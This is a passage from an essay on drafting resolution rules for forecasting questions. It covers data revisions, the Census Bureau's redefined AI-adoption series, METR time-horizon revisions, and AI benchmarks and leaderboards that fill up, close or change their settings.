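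The objection to using first releases is that they reward people for predicting the agency's errors. A forecaster who had correctly seen that employers were about to stop hiring in June 2025 would have scored worse on the first release than someone who extrapolated the trend. Unpredictable errors add luck, which averages out over many questions, but if the errors are predictable, a forecaster can gain by studying how the agency fills in missing replies instead of studying the economy. Croushore cites research that found predictable errors in the first GDP releases of the G7 countries. In tests on US inflation forecasts, though, Croushore's own attempts to correct for bias never improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

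Later figures have flaws too, because they include changes of method along with better data. Forecasters also have to wait longer for them. For a question about the next quarter's GDP or payrolls, the first release is usually the better choice, as long as the background text gives the typical size of revisions.

First prints are a poor choice for questions about growth over several years. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a bet on whether US productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029, with Brynjolfsson betting that it will. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* quotes one sentence of the terms, which doesn't name a vintage. First prints for the two end quarters would come from vintages about ten years apart, so the natural rule is to use the whole series as it stands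 when BLS first publishes the last quarter of 2029. Later revisions would still matter if the result is close. A 1% cut to the 2029 productivity level would lower the ten-year average by about 0.1 percentage points, enough to turn a 1.9% average into a loss for Brynjolfsson.

A much higher threshold makes the choice of release less important. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. If revisions stay the size they are today, a first estimate of 16% would have only about a 2% chance of being revised below 15%. But growth per person also depends on population estimates, which the Census Bureau revises separately.

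When readers care about both the headline and the underlying trend, the writer can ask two questions that resolve on different releases. For the productivity example at the start, one question would use the first figure that BLS publishes for the quarter, and the other would use the figure on the BLS website exactly one year later. The forecaster who had to answer 30% when the question didn't specify a release can then give 20% for one and 40% for the other, and readers can see that the difference comes from expected revisions.

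A pair of questions takes more of the resolver's time, and some forecasters will answer only the one that settles sooner. The two outcomes will usually be the same, so counting both questions at full weight in a ranking rewards the same knowledge twice. A simple fix is to give each question half weight.

A writer can also ask about the revision directly. After BLS sharply cut its estimates for May and June 2025, Good Judgment Open's *Will the absolute value, i.e., value regardless of the figure being positive* (2025) asked whether the next report would change the June and July job figures by more than 100,000 in total, ignoring the signs. BLS changed June by 27,000 and July by 6,000, so the answer was No. A question like this tests forecasters' understanding of the data separately from their view of the economy.

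## Writing a rule for a series that gets redefined

A vintage rule helps when an agency publishes several estimates of the same thing, but not when the agency changes what a series measures and keeps its name. The Census Bureau did this to its rate of AI use in November 2025, and the change could have flipped the answer to a question even if its vintage rule was clear.

### How the Census Bureau changed its AI question

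From September 2023, the Bureau's business survey asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reports that use by this measure rose from 4.6% of businesses at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. On November 17, 2025, the Bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions", and the first reading with the new wording was 17.3%. Willison writes that the Bureau announced the change on December 3, more than two weeks after businesses started answering the new question.

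The Bureau gave its reasons in a short document that Ramp quotes. Some businesses thought the old question did not apply to them, because they did not see themselves as producers of goods or services. Others answered No and then described in interviews how they used AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

The Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025) mentions two rounds of cognitive tests, in which researchers ask people how they understand a question. The tests ended on June 20, 2025, and were for the AI supplement, a longer set of questions, covering 15 business functions, that the Bureau added to the survey that winter. Such interviews can show that people misread a question, but not how many more will answer Yes to a new one.

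Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, spoke to a Census Bureau economist who opposed the change because it would end the only consistent record of AI adoption from 2023 to 2025. Kharazian rejects another objection, that the new wording counts weaker uses, because a large share of American work happens in back offices. But Allen explains that the Bureau worded the old question narrowly to capture significant use, and the Bureau itself contrasts such use with simple tasks such as drafting emails. A forecaster interested in how AI changes production could reasonably prefer the old question, and one interested in how many businesses have started using AI could prefer the new one.

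Nearly all of the jump came from the change in wording. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes the survey's methods and weights as unchanged when collection resumed after the government shutdown. The Bureau also drew the businesses it surveyed before and after the break from the same yearly sample.

The rate then kept rising, by about half a point per reading over the 12 weeks before the Bureau renamed AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, in its question. At that pace, the next two readings would have been 25.1% and 25.6%, but Kent Applied puts them at 24.2% and 25.0%. The second of these covers the two weeks to November 1, 2026.

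A shortfall this small could be chance, but more businesses now seem unsure how to answer. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts the share answering "do not know" at 13.9%, up from the 10% to 11% that Allen found at the end of 2025. Nobody has shown that the rename caused the increase. The increase still matters for the published rate because the Bureau divides the Yes answers by all answers, including "do not know". If 25.0% answer Yes and 13.9% answer "do not know", 29% of the businesses that gave a definite answer said Yes.

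### How the new wording flips an answer

Suppose a site had opened the question "Will AI use by US businesses reach 15% by mid-2026, according to the Census Bureau?" in September 2025, when the rate was 10%. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted a trend to the readings under the old wording and found growth of 4.4 points a year since about August 2024. At that pace, the rate would have reached only about 13% by the end of June 2026.

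The first reading under the new wording was above 15%. A resolver who looked up the Bureau's latest rate would have answered Yes before the end of 2025, even though hardly any more businesses were using AI than in September.

A splice puts the threshold and the readings on the same scale. With the rates before and after the change rounded to 10% and 17%, there are two simple ways to convert the threshold:

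ratio splice: 15 × 17/10 = 25.5%

additive splice: 15 + (17 − 10) = 22%

By mid-2026 the Bureau's highest reading was 21.7%, for the two weeks to June 28. The answer is therefore No under both splices, though that reading was within 0.3 points of the additive threshold. With a deadline at the end of August, the two splices would have given different answers. The reading for the two weeks to August 9 was 22.4%, above the additive threshold, but no reading through November 1 reached the other threshold of 25.5%.

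The thresholds also depend on which readings go into the formula. Allen's growth figures for the old wording, 3.9 points or 68% in a year, imply a level of about 9.6% in September 2025. With 9.6% and the unrounded 17.3%, the ratio threshold becomes 27.0% and the additive threshold 22.7%. Criteria that call only for "an appropriate adjustment" leave the resolver to choose both the formula and the readings.

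### What a splice assumes

The new rate is the sum of two shares of businesses. At the break, about 10% would have answered Yes to the old question, and about 7% used AI only in ways that question missed. An additive splice assumes that the second share stays at 7%, so every later rise in the new rate comes from businesses that the old question would also have counted. A ratio splice assumes that the two shares grow in proportion, so for every ten businesses added to the first share, seven are added to the second.

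Growth since the change is some evidence about which assumption is closer. If the old trend of 4.4 points a year continued, the new rate would rise by 4.4 points a year under an additive splice and by about 7.5 under a ratio splice. From mid-November 2025 to the end of June 2026, the new rate rose at about 7.2 points a year. That fits the ratio splice better, but the additive splice would also fit if adoption had sped up, and readings taken after the break can't show whether it did.

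Differences between industries suggest that the gap between the old and new rates is neither a constant number of points nor a constant proportion. Allen found that the change of wording raised the rate in professional services by 10.6 points, or 47%, and the rate in manufacturing by 7.5 points, or 159%. These figures imply old rates of about 23% and 5%, so the gap was larger in points but smaller as a proportion where more businesses already used AI. A straight line through the two industries converts 15% on the old scale to about 24% on the new one, which lies between the two national splices. This method is crude, because differences between industries in a single month may not show how the whole economy will change over time.

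Splices for a single industry are also noisier. Goldschlag gives standard errors of 1 to 3 points for the industry rates, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 1.4 to 4.2 points. The estimated jump in manufacturing is 7.5 points.

Borrowing a conversion from another survey is also risky. The St. Louis Fed article uses a European survey that asks businesses which purposes they use AI for, so the survey can measure both use in production and use for any purpose. The rate for any purpose is about five times the rate for production. Applied to the American production rate of 10%, the European relationship predicts that 45% of US businesses use AI for some purpose, but the Census Bureau measured 17%. A question writer who relied on the European data would have moved the 15% threshold to about 68%.

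### Why a period measured both ways matters

The shutdown made the Census change harder to interpret. The Bureau missed three rounds of the survey, so the last old reading and the first new one are eight weeks apart. At 4.4 points a year, about 0.7 points of the jump would have been real growth. If the resolver subtracts that, the additive gap falls from 7 points to 6.3 and the threshold from 22% to 21.3%. The June reading of 21.7% then clears the threshold, and the answer changes from No to Yes.

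| Rule | Threshold | Reading that counts | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rate as published | 15% | 21.7% | Yes |
| Ratio splice | 25.5% | 21.7% | No |
| Additive splice | 22% | 21.7% | No |
| Additive splice, less growth during the gap | 21.3% | 21.7% | Yes |
| Old wording only | 15% | 10% | No |

Even the last Yes depends on how the deadline is worded. The Bureau publishes each reading about two and a half weeks after the period ends, so the 21.7% reading appeared in July. If the question had accepted only figures published by June 30, the highest reading would have been 20.6% and the question would have resolved No.

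An agency can avoid this uncertainty by asking both the old and new questions in the same period. If the Census Bureau had given the old wording to half of the roughly 20,000 businesses that answer each round and the new wording to the other half, the two rates would have had standard errors of roughly 0.3 and 0.4 points. The gap between them would have had a margin of error of about 0.8 points at 90% confidence, before allowing for the survey's weights. Real growth would not have affected the gap, since both halves would have answered at the same time. A second split round a year later, when adoption was higher, would have shown whether the gap stays fixed or grows in proportion to adoption.

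Without such a test, the writer has to choose between a noisy estimate and one that includes real growth. Averaging six rounds on each side of the change makes the estimate steadier because it covers all six groups of businesses. But the midpoints of the two averages would be 18 weeks apart, long enough for about 1.5 points of real growth. Analysts who plot the series have mostly avoided this choice. Willison's chart leaves a gap at the change, and Poleg, in *Firms using AI*, plots the results from the two wordings as separate lines.

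### Five rules and how they fail

The rule can **follow the official successor**, so the resolver uses whatever the agency now publishes under the same name. This works well when the agency recalculates the past on the new basis, as BEA does with GDP, because the old and new figures stay comparable. It also suits readers who only want to know what the official statistic will be.

A rule that resolves on the agency's current series works badly when the agency starts a new series and leaves the old one as it was. Suppose a forecaster in September 2025 saw a 20% chance that the rate would reach 15% under the old wording, and a 30% chance of a new wording that would push it over that threshold by itself. The right forecast under this rule was 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 44%, and 30 of those 44 percentage points came from the possible change in wording. The Bureau has reworded its AI question twice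 in just over three years. If changes come at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any given year is a little under half.

**Freezing the old definition** means that only figures on the old basis count. This is the best rule when the agency keeps publishing the old series next to the new one, or when the last vintage before the change already covers the reference period. It fails for the Census question because the last reading under the old wording describes early fall 2025. With a deadline and a default of No, the question would resolve No based on a nine-month-old reading of 10%.

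The Census supplement can't fill the gap, although it covered production. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 41% of businesses using AI used it in information technology, the third most common function. Production was among the least common, so at most 41% of the 18% of businesses that used AI, or about 7% of all businesses, used it there. The figure from the old question was 10% a few months earlier. Some businesses must have counted work as "producing services" in the old question but listed it under another function, such as marketing, in the supplement.

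**Splicing by a stated formula** keeps the question close to what people forecast and is the best choice if the agency publishes a period measured both ways. The criteria must name the formula, the readings and the rounding. The rule fails when the margin is smaller than the uncertainty in the splice, as it was in June 2026. It also gets worse with each change, since a question that stayed open through the rename would need a second splice on top of the first.

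**Annul.** Annulment is reasonable when the redefinition causes a large jump and the old and new series don't overlap. Forecasters lose their work, but nobody gains or loses points because a questionnaire changed. Annulment can also bias the set of forecast questions. An agency has more reason to rewrite its survey when a technology spreads in ways the old wording misses, so annulment removes more of the cases where AI spread quickly. The remaining forecast questions could then make fast adoption look rarer than it was.

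**A panel can decide the answer.** It can use evidence that nobody expected, such as the industry rates above, and is worth the effort if the question is important enough. But by the time the panel meets, it will know which answer each splice gives, and forecasters will have to guess its views on survey methods. Both problems are smaller if the criteria give the panel one narrow task, such as estimating what the rate would have been under the old wording.

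### A successor clause for the Census question

A good successor clause has to distinguish changes that matter from those that don't. If any change of wording triggered annulment, the switch from "AI" to "SI" would have cancelled every open question on the series, even though the rate moved by only 0.4 points. Relying on the agency's description of the series is also risky, because descriptions can go out of date. A chart note on a poster for *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* still defines current use as use "in producing goods or services", although the poster's headline rate of 18% comes from the broader question.

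Under the 2025 wording, the largest change from one reading to the next was 1.4 points, in early February 2026. A limit of 2 points would therefore have ignored ordinary noise and caught the jump of November 2025. A clause for the Census question could read:

> If the Bureau changes the wording of its AI question, the resolver compares the last reading under the old wording with the first reading under the new one. If they differ by 2.0 points or less, the resolver uses later readings as published. If they differ by more, and the Bureau has published rates for the same period under both wordings, the resolver multiplies the threshold by the new rate and divides it by the old rate, using the figures as published. If the Bureau has published no such rates, the administrators annul the question, unless a reading under the old wording had already reached the threshold.

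This clause annuls the 15% question but keeps a question opened in the summer of 2026 valid after the rename. It still doesn't cover a change that moves the rate by, say, 1.5 points. A writer whose threshold is within 2 points of the current rate should lower the limit and accept that chance variation will sometimes trigger the clause.

The writer can also look for planned changes before the question opens. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025) commits the Bureau to announcing any substantive revision in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, taking public comment for 30 days, and then asking the White House budget office for approval. A forecaster who reads these notices may learn of a new question early. But the notices did not help with the rename, because the Bureau was using the new wording by October 19, 2026, only 20 days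 after the White House order.

### Other redefinitions that could affect AI forecasts

BEA has changed what GDP counts as investment before, adding software in 1999. In July 2013 it added research and development, most of which it had treated as a business expense. Together with its other changes that month, this raised the 2012 level of GDP by 3.6%. BEA also recalculated earlier years, so following the official successor was safe for anyone who took both levels from the same vintage. Comparing an old 2011 level with a new 2012 level would have turned growth of 4% into 7.7%.

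A similar change is coming for data. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring GDP, treats data as an asset, so a data set that a company builds for its own use will count as investment. Countries will adopt the standard over several years. Even if an agency applies it to the whole history, measured growth will rise if this kind of investment is growing faster than the rest of the economy. Suppose the change adds 1% to GDP in 2025 and 3% in 2030. Annual growth over those five years would then be about 0.4 points higher, which is half the gap between the growth that economists in the Chicago Fed paper expected overall and the growth they expected if AI progresses rapidly. A question about GDP in 2030 could specify the last vintage before BEA adopts the new standard, though a writer who wants GDP to capture AI's full contribution might prefer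 a vintage that uses it.

Changes to occupation codes can distort the answers to questions about which jobs AI is replacing. The federal classification gained a separate code for data scientists in its 2018 edition, and the household survey switched to codes based on that edition in January 2020. People moved into the new category from others without changing jobs. Most such moves are between neighboring codes, so they affect a question about all computer and mathematical occupations less than one about a single job title. If the question must use a single title, the criteria should require both figures being compared to use the same edition of the codes.

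Industry codes can also put a business in an unexpected sector. Allen points out that drug companies count as manufacturers and life sciences research firms as professional services, so a question about AI use in "health care" leaves out some of the businesses most likely to use AI. In the Census survey, a business that operates in more than one sector counts in the national rate but in none of the sector rates. A finance company that buys a software firm could therefore drop out of the finance rate, though only once the Bureau updates its records.

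Data center electricity use has no official definition, so each publisher decides what to count. The International Energy Agency estimated consumption at about 460 terawatt-hours for 2022, including cryptocurrency mining, and about 415 terawatt-hours for 2024, excluding it. A resolver who compared the two figures would find a 10% fall, even though AI data center construction was booming.

The boundary matters even more for AI's share of electricity. The Chicago Fed paper's question is about AI servers, which the researchers estimated used 1.0% of US electricity in 2024. If cooling and power supply add 30%, the share rises to 1.3%, enough to cross a 1.2% threshold. The criteria should therefore state whether cooling and cryptocurrency mining count, and whether the total includes electricity that data centers generate on site. They should also require that the starting and ending figures both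 come from the publisher's latest report.

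## Figures published by AI evaluators and companies

Evaluators and AI companies publish most of the figures that describe AI directly, and they can change their methods much faster than a statistical agency can. In February 2026, an unusually large benchmark revision changed the count of US jobs by 0.5%. Two weeks earlier, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, raised its main measure of OpenAI's GPT-5 by 55%. METR changed its published results twice in the first ten weeks of 2026 and replaced part of its test again in November.

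### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives AI models software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. It rates each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

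To get the human times, METR pays contractors to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If nobody has attempted a task, or nobody has succeeded, a researcher estimates the time. Each model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rates:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Setting p to 80% gives a horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is about a tenth of h if β is 0.6. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is a little over one. A question about "METR's time horizon" therefore has to specify the success rate.

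### The January 2026 version

METR published a new version of its time horizon measure on January 29, 2026. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the total from 170 to 228, and it changed 53 others. It also ran the tests on different software. METR listed the old and new horizons for several models, and some differed enough to change the answer to a question with a round-number threshold.

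| Model | Old horizon | New horizon | Threshold | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 5 hours | No, then Yes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 3 hours | No, then Yes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 2 hours | No, then Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 1 hour | No, then a tie |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes, then No |

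The new estimates mostly lie within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals are very wide. For GPT-5, the old interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes and the new one runs from 117 to 480. Both include three hours, so neither version gives strong evidence about whether GPT-5 had passed three hours.

The software accounts for part of the change. When METR ran the old tasks on the new software, Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 to 270 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The new tasks then raised Opus 4.5's figure by more than the software had lowered it. The new version has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. METR's own analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

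The revision also changed METR's estimate of how quickly horizons grow:

| Models released | Doubling time, old version | Doubling time, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The answer to "Is METR's doubling time under 150 days?" is No in both versions for models since 2019 and Yes in both for models since 2024. For models since 2023, it changed from No to Yes. The difference matters for a forecast because a horizon that doubles every 165 days grows 4.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 131 days grows 6.9-fold.

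METR lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, which shortened the doubling time. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor would have left the doubling time unchanged, because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times that of the first GPT-4 in the old version and 91 times in the new one. The row for models since 2019 hardly changed because METR did not retest the earliest models and reused their old figures.

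Doubling times estimated over short periods are even less stable. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 109 days before Anthropic released Opus 4.5. The old figures for these two models imply a doubling time of about 102 days, and the new ones imply 188. The revision made progress since 2023 look faster, but made progress in late 2025 look slower.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data, allowing for more uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a good reason to ask about growth rather than levels, but growth questions can still be affected by a change of tasks, which cut the doubling time by 21% in January.

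A stable doubling time may not mean steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian estimated that tasks barely get harder for AI models as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth since 2023 took place in the easy range. The horizon of Anthropic's best model then went from about 5 hours to about 12 in two and a half months, when a forecaster could reasonably have expected a slowdown.

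### A correction and a ceiling

METR added Opus 4.6 to its results on February 20, 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the first reported horizon as about 14.5 hours. On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its model, and the figure fell to 11 hours and 59 minutes. The correction changed the answer to "Does Opus 4.6 have a horizon of at least 12 hours?" from Yes to No, with the new figure one minute below the threshold. Anyone reading a summary that rounds to "about 12 hours" would still answer Yes.

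The mistake was a penalty term that favored small values of β, which made every model's curve too flat. Strong models pass most of the tasks, so the point where their success rate falls to 50% is near the far end of the data. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons came out too long. According to METR, the fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

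METR then tested how much other reasonable choices would change the result. For Opus 4.6, it found the following:

| Choice | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As published after the fix | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks whose text is public | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The second row seems backwards, because a model that did better on short tasks would get a shorter horizon. The formula assumes that a strong model almost never fails a very short task, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

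The third row depends on very few tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on some public machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR suspects the gap shows how much a handful of tasks can affect results.

Noise in the human times could make the figure too high or too low. METR roughly estimates that correcting for the noise would lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The first correction would lower a 12-hour horizon to about 8 hours, and the second would raise it to 15 to 18 hours.

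The test was also running out of hard tasks. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and few take more than 8. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Since May 8, 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

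Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15. Almost 80% of the forecast's probability was in the range that METR later called unreliable. METR then estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Metavert. That estimate can settle a question with a threshold of 16 hours but not one with a threshold of 24.

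METR updated the measure again on November 20, 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers grade them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar". A question asking whether METR found an AI-designed evaluation good enough could resolve either way based on that article, so the criteria should name the grade that counts as a Yes.

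The article also attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original plot. The original estimate was about seven months, and a figure close to four months comes from the January 2026 version, for models since 2023. A question about METR's results should use METR's own page and data as its resolution source rather than newspaper reports.

### Writing a question about a time horizon

The earlier formula for the chance of a flip can help decide how far the threshold should be from the figure people expect. Horizons change by proportions, so the formula works better on their logarithms. METR's January comparison lists old and new figures for seven models, and the root mean square of the changes was a factor of about 1.5. If future revisions are normally distributed on the log scale, with a mean of zero and that spread, the chances of a flip are as follows.

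| First figure, compared with the threshold | Chance that a revision flips the answer |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times as long | 33% |
| 1.5 times as long | 17% |
| Twice as long | 5% |

These numbers come from only seven models, and the two versions of GPT-4 account for most of the spread. The figures for all five newer models rose, so the assumption of no tendency up or down may also be wrong.

A revision of this size matters less for a question about when a horizon will be reached. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 55% increase equals 83 days of progress. That would have little effect on a forecast of the year in which horizons pass 100 hours, but it could easily make a forecast of the month wrong.

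Counting the first estimate METR publishes for each model deals with later revisions to that model. It doesn't help with a model that METR has yet to test, because METR may have changed the tasks by then. Freezing the old version doesn't work for long either. METR still shows its original estimates, but it stopped calculating them for models released after November 2025. A clause could combine the two rules:

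> Will METR report a 50% time horizon of 60 hours or more for any AI model by June 30, 2027? The question uses METR's first published estimate for each model, including any correction METR makes within 14 days. If METR gives only a lower bound, or labels the estimate unreliable, the model counts only if the lower bound or the bottom of METR's interval is at least 60 hours. If METR changes its tasks, the resolver takes the five longest-horizon models that METR has measured on both versions and finds the median ratio of new to old horizon. For models first tested on the new version, the resolver multiplies the 60-hour threshold by that ratio. If METR has measured fewer than five models on both versions, the administrators annul the question.

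The 14 days would have caught the March correction, which came 11 days after the first figure for Opus 4.6. The conversion would have worked less well in January, because the ratios for the five models with the longest horizons ran from 1.07 to 1.55 and a single conversion can't fit them all. Their median was 1.17, which turns a five-hour threshold into 352 minutes. Opus 4.5 falls short of that with 320, as it fell short of five hours on the old tasks. A three-hour threshold becomes 211 minutes, so GPT-5's 214 would have been enough for a Yes, although GPT-5 fell well short of three hours on the old tasks.

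A question about "the best AI model" also shouldn't depend on METR having tested that model. METR doesn't promise to cover every release, and in August 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon. A question about "any model that METR has measured" covers less than readers want to know, but a resolver can check the answer.

Revisions can mislead forecasters as well as question writers. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a survey that asked people to predict AI benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion. The survey closed on January 25, four days before METR replaced its tasks, so anyone who extrapolated from METR's published horizons was using figures that were about to change. If a survey includes such a measure, its criteria should state which version the starting figure comes from.

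### Indexes and leaderboards

When an AI benchmark, which is a set of test tasks, becomes too easy, one solution is to combine it with others. Each benchmark can only distinguish between models over a limited range. For example, two weak models may both score 0% even if one is better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical method that puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale by linking them through models tested on more than one. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

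An index that combines tests will outlast any one of them, but its past values can change when tests are added. Suppose the index starts with one test, on which model A solves half the tasks and model B solves 73%. On the log-odds scale that such indexes typically use, B leads by 1 unit. The publisher then adds a second test, on which both models solve half the tasks. If the two tests count equally, B's lead falls to about half a unit, although neither model nor its result on the first test has changed. A question about the lead should take both scores from the same release of the index, and a question about one model reaching a fixed score should say whether the first published score or the latest one counts.

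On some leaderboards, visitors see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. Polymarket runs markets on which company has the top AI model, and their criteria specify whether to use style control, whether the score or the rank decides, and how to break a tie. Style control adjusts for the length and formatting of answers, which can win votes without making an answer more useful.

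These invented figures show why each choice matters:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1,504 ± 6 | 1,501 ± 5 |
| Score with style control | 1,489 ± 6 | 1,494 ± 5 |
| Rank, if overlapping scores share a place | 1 | 1 |

Model A leads by score, model B leads with style control on, and the two tie for first by rank. If the site turns style control on by default before the deadline, the first table a resolver sees will show a different winner. The criteria should therefore name the setting rather than rely on the default view.

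A three-point lead on a leaderboard is very small. On the chess-style scale that many leaderboards use, a model with a lead of d points is expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its votes against the other, which is 50.4% when d is 3. Telling this from an even split with 90% confidence would take about 36,000 direct votes between the two models. Markets on the top model can still settle without dispute, because some model will be first in the table at the chosen minute. But if the top two scores are close, forecasters are mostly predicting chance, and the question needs a mechanical tie-break such as alphabetical order, which is arbitrary but leaves no room for argument.

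### When an AI benchmark fills up or closes

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real Python software problems that human reviewers checked for errors. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people had forecast what the best scores would be at the end of 2025. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the actual result was 80.9%.

The forecasts were close to the highest possible score on the test. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, so a model that does everything right might score only 90% to 95%. Epoch AI also counted the problems solved by at least one of the models it had run, and these made up 87% of the test. A question with a 90% threshold would have required a single model to solve 15 more problems than all of those models had solved between them.

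In February 2026, OpenAI declared that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark gives the reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing the problems in training raises scores, while the faulty tests lower them. A faulty test rejects a correct solution that differs from the original, but it could pass a model that memorized the original. So a score above the ceiling that faulty tests supposedly set might be a sign of memorization.

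Suppose a question asks whether any company will report a score of 95% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2026. If companies stop publishing scores before one reaches 95%, the question resolves No even if newer models could reach it. Forecasters would therefore also have to predict whether companies will keep reporting scores. The question writer can reduce this problem by naming an independent evaluator that runs the test on new models, though that evaluator may also stop using it.

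A question that uses an AI benchmark should set its threshold well below the benchmark's estimated ceiling, which for SWE-bench Verified would rule out 90%. The criteria should specify the version of the test and the conditions, such as the number of attempts and the help a model gets. For example, the 2025 survey's question on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, counted only "unguided" scores, where models get no list of intermediate steps. The criteria should also name whose scores count and say whether the question resolves No, is annulled or switches to another test if the maintainers retire the benchmark.

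Switching to a harder test usually changes the question. Someone who forecast a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was not forecasting scores on its replacement, where the same model might get 40%. If several models have taken both tests, a splice is possible, but once scores approach the maximum on the old test, the strongest models will have nearly the same score and the conversion will be poor. It is better to annul the question if no model had reached the threshold before the old test was withdrawn. If one had, the question can still resolve Yes, unless the maintainers have shown that the score was invalid.

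Other questions in the 2025 survey show how much can go wrong with a test that is still running:

- RE-Bench has seven machine learning problems. The survey's final score of 1.13 came from a Gemini 3 Pro test on only five of them. If the model had averaged less than about 1.03 on the other two, its score on all seven would have been below the median forecast of 1.1.
- OSWorld tests simple computer use. Epoch AI first gave the year's best score as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. That would have flipped a question with a threshold of 70%.
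- The best known score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, went from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model. The survey's organizers updated the reference figures several weeks after it opened, so people who answered at different times had different starting points. The AI Futures Project handled this by showing separate rankings for the 138 people who had forecast before o3 and the 275 who had forecast after it.

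Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made these decisions for the 2025 survey and also chose the scoring method. Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason, though colleagues from the project took part under their own names.

### Categories that a company controls

Forecasters in the same survey predicted whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models in four areas. OpenAI raised the level in three. For the fourth, persuasion, the median forecaster gave a 40% chance of a rise from medium to high. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, and the question was resolved as not applicable.

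A company's rating depends on what its models can do, how it tests them and how it defines each level. Epoch AI thinks that some forecasters expected OpenAI to underreport rising risks, which is a forecast about the company's behavior. If readers care about what the models can do, a question about an outside evaluator's results would be more suitable. If they care about the company's policy, the question should include the removal of a category as a possible outcome, so that forecasters can put a probability on it and don't lose their work if it happens.

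### Company revenue

An AI company's published revenue depends on the period it covers and on what counts as a sale. News reports usually give annualized revenue, which is typically the latest month multiplied by 12. If sales are growing quickly, this figure is far above what the company earned in the past year.

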